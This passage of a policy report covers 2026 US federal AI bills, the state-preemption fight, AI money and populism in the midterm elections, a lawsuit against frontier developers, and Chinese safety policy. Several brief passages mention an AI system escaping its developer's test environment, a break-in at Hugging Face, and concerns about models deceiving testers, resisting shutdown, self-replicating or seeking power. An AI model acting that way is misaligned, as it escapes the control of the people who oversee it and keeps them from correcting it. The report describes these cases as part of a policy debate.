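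The draft would also have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it. Trahan's office put its current funding at $15 million. The full amount would have raised the centre's budget from far below that of Britain's institute to somewhat above it, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year.

The federal draft's penalties were much heavier than those in the states. A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The main duties applied to developers with revenue above $500 million, as in California. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

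### What it took away

In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and separately listed two California laws that it would preempt. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The other, which the draft would have partly preempted, requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

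State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules, so the three states would have kept some influence. But the rules would have been a ceiling that no state legislature could exceed. State laws had been getting stronger, most recently with Illinois's audits, and the ceiling would have stopped that.

Under the draft, states could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and their laws on civil rights, employment, copyright, privacy and child sexual abuse material would have survived. The title of Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* therefore overstates the case, but the consumer group was right to worry about the boundary between use and development. For example, a company might have to retrain its model to comply with a state law that forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm among teenagers. That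 law looks like a rule about use, but the company's lawyers would then argue that the state was regulating development.

Three years is a long time in AI development. About that much time passed between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and over that period frontier models went from drafting emails to breaking into computers. The freeze's expiry date would at least have forced Congress to return to the subject. It would also have given companies a reason to ask for an extension.

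### Opposition from former allies

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour. More than 130 groups signed a letter against it. A few days before the draft appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. The group's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling.

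This was a peculiar target for a group that wants rules on catastrophic risk, because Trahan was offering more on that subject than any earlier preemption proposal had. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI openly acknowledged the tension, praising the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposing preemption, partly because states had done much more on child safety and consumer protection.

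His second reason makes sense for someone with allies, but it has nothing to do with loss of control. The draft also covered workforce policy, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Adding those topics gave his allies little reason to give up state laws they cared about.

### Whether to take the deal

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that a broad alliance can't accept a narrow safety deal, and the June draft shows why this might be true. Audits of frontier models do nothing for songwriters or lorry drivers, who would have lost the chance of a useful state law and received nothing they had asked for. Such an alliance can agree to block something because every member gains from blocking it, but it can agree to a bargain only if nearly all of them benefit. The AI safety community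 must then choose between deserting its allies and turning down much of what it has wanted since 2023.

Rejecting a preemption deal is risky because the next offer may be worse. In 2025, Cruz and Blackburn nearly reached a deal that made concessions to two groups to end their opposition but left out catastrophic risk. A future Congress could draft a similar deal more carefully. Someone who expects very dangerous models within a few years also has to weigh the risk of going those years without federal rules.

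The reply is that the community will get better terms by waiting, because models will become visibly more dangerous and every new state law will give companies another reason to want a federal one. On this view, accepting preemption would also give companies the main thing they want, leaving them less reason to negotiate again.

Writing for LawAI, Bullock took a middle position. He judged the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good as written. He still wanted Congress to legislate as soon as possible, because the government was already restricting models under old laws not designed for AI, without due process for the companies affected. His view implies that the two sides should argue about how much state law to displace, since both the draft's safety rules and its preemption clause could change.

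The June offer's provision to put CAISI into law was arguably never much of a concession. Three weeks later the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to do the same, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. If Congress would establish the centre anyway, the AI safety community did not need to give up state laws to get it.

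### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the most advanced models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when deploying it and report critical safety incidents. Companies with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Only the largest companies, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must hire a verification organisation.

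The new tiers cover some companies that spend heavily but earn little, which the revenue test in the state laws would miss. A laboratory that trains huge models but sells almost nothing would still be exempt from the framework duty. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, which they would need if developers learned to train dangerous models for less money.

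The bill handles loss of control better than the state laws, which require a report only after a death or injury. The summary lists loss of control as a critical safety incident in its own right, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted, though lawyers might dispute that based on the detailed definition.

Its most striking addition is an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and justify the order at a hearing, and the company could go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million per day.

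The new procedure would be far more orderly than the Fable letter of June. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. They might still use export law and give another reason, such as Chinese espionage, so the procedure wouldn't completely rule out another such letter.

The inspectors' standard is more worrying because it sets no fixed limit on how much risk the public has to bear. It treats mitigation as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that expects its model to cure cancer can justify a lot of danger. The developer also chooses and pays the inspector, as in Illinois, although the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the inspectors were independent. The summary describes nothing that would stop the release of a model with inadequate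 safeguards unless the danger was imminent.

Preemption became much narrower. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits, verification or incident reporting, but they could regulate almost everything else. California's law on training data was no longer a target. The summary says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. The summary doesn't mention the three-year expiry, so the narrower ban may also last longer.

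### Who gained from the narrower bill

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer rights and technology group, now supported the bill. The change to preemption had met the group's central concern, because states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

This is a problem for the strongest form of Leicht's argument, since one member of the wider opposition accepted a narrow safety deal. But it accepted because the deal no longer affected its own interests. After the July revision, the only state laws the bill explicitly targeted were the ones the AI safety community had fought for, even though the community had defended everyone's laws in June.

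In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the improvements but still objected to preemption. It also complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, however, employees could use the bill's incident-reporting channel, though nothing would stop their employer from firing them afterwards. The June draft had protected whistleblowers across the whole industry. Dropping that protection was a clear loss for safety, and it's hard to see who benefited apart from the companies.

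Even so, people who had advised waiting could point to real progress in seven weeks. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, called that speed "astounding" for Congress and praised the bill's "new teeth". Criticism probably did more than the break-ins to improve the bill. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Peters credited researchers, experts and civil-society advocates. Houchin mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week", but the sponsors must have written most of the text by then.

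### After the break-ins

The break-ins mattered more in August and September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the six sponsors, had already called the situation a "four-alarm fire". He now wanted to add language on containment, meaning measures to keep an AI system inside its developer's test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He also wanted a committee to hold a September markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it.

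A duty to contain a model during tests would be a significant change. Most of the bill requires companies to plan, disclose and submit to checks, but this duty would require them to prevent an outcome. Governors removed that kind of obligation from the California and New York bills.

On 16 September, ten members wrote to House leaders asking for urgent action on "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Obernolte and two other Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, signed the letter. It followed the attack on Hugging Face and warnings from people at leading AI companies about existential risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The members asked leaders to advance existing bipartisan bills but left open what should happen to state laws.

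House leaders had other priorities. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a plan to address catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

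### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set minimum federal rules and let stronger state laws stand. This conceded the point her critics had campaigned on since June. Under the revision, states could again use one another's laws as a starting point.

The same day, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, and create a limited emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it would leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards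 of their own". Beyer was still asking experts to comment on the forthcoming text.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act as introduced, July | SAFE AI Act outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No state rules on model development for three years | No new state duties on frontier transparency, audits, verification or incident reports | States can go further |
| Outside checks | Audits and licensed inspectors for large developers | Audits for large developers, licensed inspectors for the very largest | Outside review of companies' work |
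| Ways to stop a violation or a dangerous model | Court injunctions | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Targeted emergency power |
| Republican backers | Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin | Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin | Maloy |

It is unclear whether Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin still support the revised FRONTIER Act. Trahan's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, calls it "her updated" act and opens without naming another sponsor, while the July launch included statements from all six sponsors. A press release from one office doesn't prove that the others have left, and the full text of the revision had not yet been released.

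There are good reasons to doubt that they will all stay, however. A single national standard was what Obernolte had mainly wanted from Democrats. He and Trahan had argued for one in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Houchin's case against a patchwork of state laws applies equally to a floor. In the advocacy coalition framework's terms, preemption seems to have been a secondary belief that Trahan could trade away, but it may well be a core belief for Obernolte.

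A 2026 study in the journal *Policy & Internet* traces how early AI policymaking became partisan, but the fight over preemption has so far not followed party lines neatly. Blackburn, Greene and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium Cruz wanted, while Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam accepted a limit on state power that many Democrats disliked. Maloy, a Republican, supports a floor of federal safety rules while defending states' rights. However, a bill that kept Maloy but lost Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin would have less Republican support than the June draft.

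The people who advised waiting were right about the terms, which improved in July and again in November. Leicht worried that a deal might not pass, and the evidence still supports him. Each concession to the alliance has made the bill better for safety advocates and less useful to companies that want a single set of rules. Those companies may now have a different reason to accept a federal law, because a statute with hearings and written findings would protect them from another Fable order. But it isn't clear that they value that protection as much as freedom from fifty state legislatures.

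Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, elected in November.

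## Populists, unions and the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), and the new Congress will inherit the unfinished AI bills. By the election, the catastrophic-risk argument had attracted left-wing and right-wing populists, politicians who set ordinary people against a powerful elite. The argument appealed to people who already thought AI companies had too much power, because it implies that whoever builds an AI system is to blame if people lose control of it.

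### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter in 2023, held the Pro-Human Assembly at a Washington hotel. Several hundred people came. The main speakers were Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, who had helped fight the moratorium on state AI laws the year before.

Jacob Coxon was also on the programme. He had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier, aged 27, after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he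 did not call it fake.

The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Fortune (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of it. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

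Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. That omission probably made the warning easier for coalitions to adopt, because they could add their own remedies, as Sanders and Bannon each did.

*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sanders telling the audience, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." He said AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and asked Donald Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. On 3 September, he and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had announced a bill with the same aims. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

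Sanders has probably changed the AI safety argument less than any other politician who has adopted it. He has focused on jobs for decades, but his record suggests that he also takes catastrophic risk seriously. In a letter to the AI companies, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he cited both "human loss of control" and "the creation of potentially dangerous viruses", which are the two halves of the original argument. He had also spoken of "the survival of the human race" at an event with Chinese and American scientists, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*.

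Bannon kept less of the safety argument, warning of danger in general terms and naming a culprit. Responsible Statecraft reports that he has called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind", and he told Axios before the event that "the Oligarchs" had put the nation and mankind in jeopardy. On stage he said that Congress would take too long to slow AI down, so the president would have to act alone.

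Bannon and Sanders disagreed about China. According to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home, denying China chips and access to American technology. Sanders wanted Xi to sign a treaty. A government could try to do both, but a quarantine would make a treaty harder to reach. Safety advocates and China hawks have the same disagreement over export controls.

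Neither remedy was likely to be adopted that month. Bannon's depended on Trump, who had said two days earlier that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies, not Congress, should police safety and that a moratorium would let China catch up, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). But Sanders gained an ally the next day, when Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI.

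The rest of the programme bundled the control of superintelligence with other concerns about AI. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists an archbishop, an evangelical leader, two film actors, Senator Marsha Blackburn, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Randi Weingarten, who heads the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to make safety "as important as innovation". Her example of a solution was an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training, which is sensible but unrelated to whether anyone can switch off a superintelligence.

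The organisers had written demands broad enough for all these people to support. The institute's Pro-Human Declaration calls for a moratorium on superintelligence until scientists have proved it safe, and for compulsory off-switches, according to daily.dev's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*. It also covers concentrated power, individual liberty and companies' legal liability. Here the AI safety community combined the demands itself and kept its most ambitious one. Trading away any of the others might lose supporters. Garcia said that parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good law on children's online safety.

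Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, found that the audience was eager to take on the industry but had no clear way to do so. It applauded vigorously when Casar promised to ban "AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control". Casar and Sanders also attacked the political committees that were then spending millions on the midterms.

### Who paid, and for what

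The committees were mostly super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) divides the groups that wanted tougher rules into two kinds. Public First comes from the AI safety community and courts both parties. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are populist groups set up to punish candidates close to the AI industry.

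| Network | Main donors | Message | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | AI will bring abundance, and one federal law should override the states | Lost competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and won mostly in safe seats |
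| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million, to its nonprofit arm), Dario Amodei ($1 million), Anthropic researchers | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so developers need binding rules that both parties support | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, unions of teachers and professors | The industry's money should be toxic for any candidate who takes it | All five of its targets lost |
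| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors, under a team that includes Rob Flaherty of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | Democrats should stand up to the companies that control AI | All six of its targets lost |

Leading the Future copied a strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. The strategy is to raise so much money that politicians avoid offending the group's backers. It partly backfired by bringing in donors on the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, said in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) that he started giving because he didn't want a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" group to frighten candidates into silence.

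It also embarrassed OpenAI. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because the company's own staff revolted. Guardrails Alliance had helped organise tech workers against the industry's spending. The group began in June as a $5 million super PAC for tech workers and unions (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*) and had raised $11.7 million by October.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit that received its $40 million from spending the money on elections, a restriction that is rarely mentioned. The sum therefore doesn't belong in a total of campaign spending, although a nonprofit with a large donor for its lobbying can use its other donors' money elsewhere.

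### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for AI money in the midterms run from $48 million to $250 million, mostly because they measure different things.

Curi's figure for "AI safety" money up to mid-October is the lowest. It covers only one side and includes gifts from individual researchers as well as organised groups. Gage's total of $72.3 million comes from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. It counts what AI super PACs had reported spending for or against federal candidates by 6 November, with $27.9 million from groups that wanted lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups that wanted rules. When Leading the Future launched with about $100 million, most people did not expect the side that wanted rules to spend more.

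A different tracker, run by the writer Molly White, put spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two trackers probably differ because they use different definitions of an AI group. The highest total, $250 million, comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) and includes cryptocurrency money. White attributes $170 million of it to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to her tracker's figure.

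None of these counts covers state elections, where AI super PACs were also active (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Nor do they account for all of Leading the Future's money. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future raised more than $140 million and finished with just over $20 million. Its reported spending of $27.9 million does not seem to explain the difference. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

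PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) counts about $4 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races over the whole cycle. Even the larger figure for AI groups is only about 2% of that.

### New York's 12th district

The two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent more than two-fifths of their primary money opposing or supporting one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan seat. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts their combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent in the primaries.

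Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. It's difficult to say whether Leading the Future or Public First got the better result. Leading the Future's target lost, but to another supporter of regulation. Public First spent about $15 million on the losing side, though it might have been happy with Lasher anyway. Anton Leicht, who had argued that a broad alliance can't accept a narrow safety deal, writes in *The Flood* that nobody has a compelling account of what the money did, since Lasher had been the favourite from the start.

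Leicht thinks the race did harm outside New York, because AI money tends to make any race it is spent on about AI. Some candidates responded by refusing to discuss AI. Bores was more positive, telling The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Both may be right, if voters heard more about AI while politicians became more nervous about mentioning it.

The industry became more careful. In late October Sledge calculated that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats. White describes how Fairshake also produces impressive statistics by backing likely winners. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

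### What voters saw in the ads

In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, by press accounts, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews's ads portrayed Graham as the president's puppet, who cared more about his data centre than about her constituents' cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Andrews won. The ads used the industry's spending as evidence against the candidate it supported, as Guardrails Alliance had hoped, and did not depend on any theory about superintelligence.

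Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in a Semafor report that *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes. The analysis counts the two subjects together, so it can't show how many ads mentioned catastrophe. But a candidate would have had to explain the risk of extinction within a thirty-second ad, whereas voters who pay electricity bills already understand the complaint about data centres.

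Groups from the AI safety community made the same choice. When Americans for Responsible Innovation advertised against Lori Trahan's preemption draft in June, its ads left out the draft's safety provisions, according to Leicht. They linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The group is connected to Public First, whose donors mostly give because they fear a catastrophe, but the ads shown to Massachusetts voters did not mention this.

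At least one candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, asked for much more than limits on data centres. He had proposed a federal agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Common Dreams reports that in September he decided this was not enough and backed a pause. He beat the Republican, Mike Rogers, although a pro-AI group had spent about $1 million to help Rogers. His win suggests that a candidate can back a pause and still win, at least in a good year for Democrats, but it doesn't show that backing the pause gained him votes.

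### Data centres on the ballot

Voters gave their clearest verdict on data centres in local ballot measures rather than candidate races. On election day, 41 measures in 10 states dealt with data centres, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, imposed conditions on large data-centre companies that seek tax breaks. Elsewhere people voted for temporary moratoriums, sometimes to stop a specific project.

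Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects". In a Gallup survey that May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Right-wing and left-wing populists were on the same side here. The disagreement over China that divided Sanders from Bannon did not arise, because objections to a local data centre don't depend on views about China.

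In NBC's exit poll, which Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, a high share for an issue that barely featured in 2024. But the question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity prices would have given the same answer as one who feared human extinction. The poll is good evidence that AI now matters in elections, but it gives almost no indication of which part of the argument voters have taken up.

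Some people do see data centres as a way to address the larger problem. Sen. Bernie Sanders wants a national moratorium on new ones to "slow down the revolution" and protect workers, according to his office's *‘Slow this thing down’*. A national halt would probably delay frontier models, whereas a ban in one town mostly sends the developer to another. If enough towns ban data centres, construction will get slower and more expensive everywhere, but companies can still train whatever they like in the ones they already have.

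These local measures are nevertheless the only part of the populist campaign that has become binding. They govern land, water and power, and none requires a company to test a model. House leaders likewise responded to the same pressure by scheduling a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to shield households from the energy costs of data centres, while the FRONTIER Act sat in committee.

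### The trouble with eleven out of eleven

By Gage's count, the two populist groups had eleven targets, and all eleven lost. This slightly overstates their record because both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so they beat ten different people. More importantly, nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

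Public First's results support the same explanation. Four of the Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. Four of its Republicans lost, and only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, those Republicans should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

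Republican money backed losing candidates almost everywhere, whether or not the ads were about AI. According to PaidForPolitics, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans put 3% of its $345.1 million behind winners, while one of its Democratic counterparts put all of its $281.5 million behind winners.

Newsweek tried to test the effect of AI policy by scoring members of Congress from sceptic to booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election, 13 were boosters. That count means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, because Republicans as a group lean towards boosting data centres. The scores are also rather crude. Newsweek classed Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, one of the Republicans who lost, as a booster even though he had signed September's letter asking House leaders to act on AI before a catastrophe.

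The swing against Republicans can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles who lost to a democratic socialist. Leading the Future had supported Gomez, and Guardrails Alliance had opposed him. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in southern New Jersey as a sign that data centres mattered. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article in Talking Points Memo, argues the same for the whole country. Anger about data centres may well have added to the swing. Measuring how much would require comparing similar districts with and without a local dispute over data centres, and even that would be better evidence about the effect of data centres than about the effect of the super PACs.

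Politicians' beliefs about the result could matter more than its actual causes. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, said beforehand that the test was whether candidates who took AI money would lose and whether people would see the money as a central reason. There were such defeats, and much of the press described the money as a central reason for them. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it will be back in 2028.

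### Catastrophe as an unfair business practice

On 12 November, nine days after the election, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen, which had opposed Trahan's June draft, was one of the plaintiffs. According to Claims Journal's "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development", the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

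The reasoning is roughly that a company behaves unfairly if it keeps building a product that its own leaders think might kill everyone. Sanders had used the same tactic in his bill, and his office presents the proposed ban as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Public Citizen had also been collecting such material, and it publicised Coxon's resignation within days in *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*.

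Suing under California's Unfair Competition Law is an ingenious way to seek a pause without a law that mentions AI. The statute forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a judge can order a company to stop them. "Unfair" is vague enough to cover conduct that no legislator foresaw. Under one test, courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. To apply that test to frontier AI, a judge would have to decide how likely extinction is, which experts have failed to agree on for twenty years.

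The plaintiffs may never get that far. A private party can sue under the statute only if it has already lost money or property because of the practice, and nobody has yet lost either to a future catastrophe. In 2023 the California Supreme Court did allow an organisation to count staff time spent responding to a harmful practice, so the nonprofits have an argument, but they would have to base it on their staff time rather than on the extinction they fear.

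This is a legal form of bundling, because the catastrophic-risk argument now depends on a consumer-protection claim. If a judge dismisses the case on the question of lost money, the court will not have ruled on whether AI is dangerous, but the companies can still announce that they won. The suit could also make the evidence scarcer. Hubinger's estimate carried weight because he works for Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Now that plaintiffs quote such warnings in court, a company's lawyers have good reason to ask its staff to stop making them.

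## China: safety arguments inside a one-party state

Americans who fear advanced AI can sue the companies, campaign against them or vote out politicians who support them. In China, the Communist Party tolerates no lobby that campaigns against its policies, and voters cannot remove its leaders. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has still spread there, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. But the binding rules on Chinese companies mostly cover the content their models produce, while the official texts on catastrophic risk are nonbinding guidance.

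### How experts reach the leadership

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main channel for new policy ideas in China. They advise ministries, sit on expert committees and run state-backed laboratories. University presidents are generally party officials, so research rarely strays far from national goals.

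Most Chinese warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe have come from a few well-connected people. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Xi has publicly praised his work. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed both the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. They voice these concerns openly in China. In 2024 Yao told a conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

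An idea from this group can enter policy through an advisory committee. In 2021 a committee that Xue chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Five years later Xi used almost the same words. But he had already asked for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable" in 2018, when the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, held its first study session on AI. So the party hardly needed scientists to persuade it that control was desirable. The scientists probably contributed a more specific worry, that a model might deceive the people testing it or resist being switched off.

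At a study session, an academic lectures and Xi speaks. The sessions matter because the official summary sets priorities for the rest of the bureaucracy. The summary of the second session on AI, in April 2025, warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to handle technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, but did not specify the risks.

### Scientists' dialogues and a Chinese safety institute

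Chinese experts also gained standing at home by working with foreigners. Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. The first statement, signed in Oxford in October 2023, called for coordinated global action to stop uncontrolled frontier development from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, signers including Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio proposed *red lines*, things that no AI system should be able to do: copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyber-attacks alone, or deceive its makers about any of this.

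Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety, publishes an English newsletter on what Chinese laboratories and ministries release, and one of its staff helped to write Bengio's International AI Safety Report. In July 2025 Concordia wrote a risk framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework sets "red lines" for intolerable dangers and "yellow lines" for early warnings, and it covers self-replication and strategic deception as well as biological and cyber misuse. When the laboratory tested recent models against it, none crossed a red line, though some crossed yellow ones.

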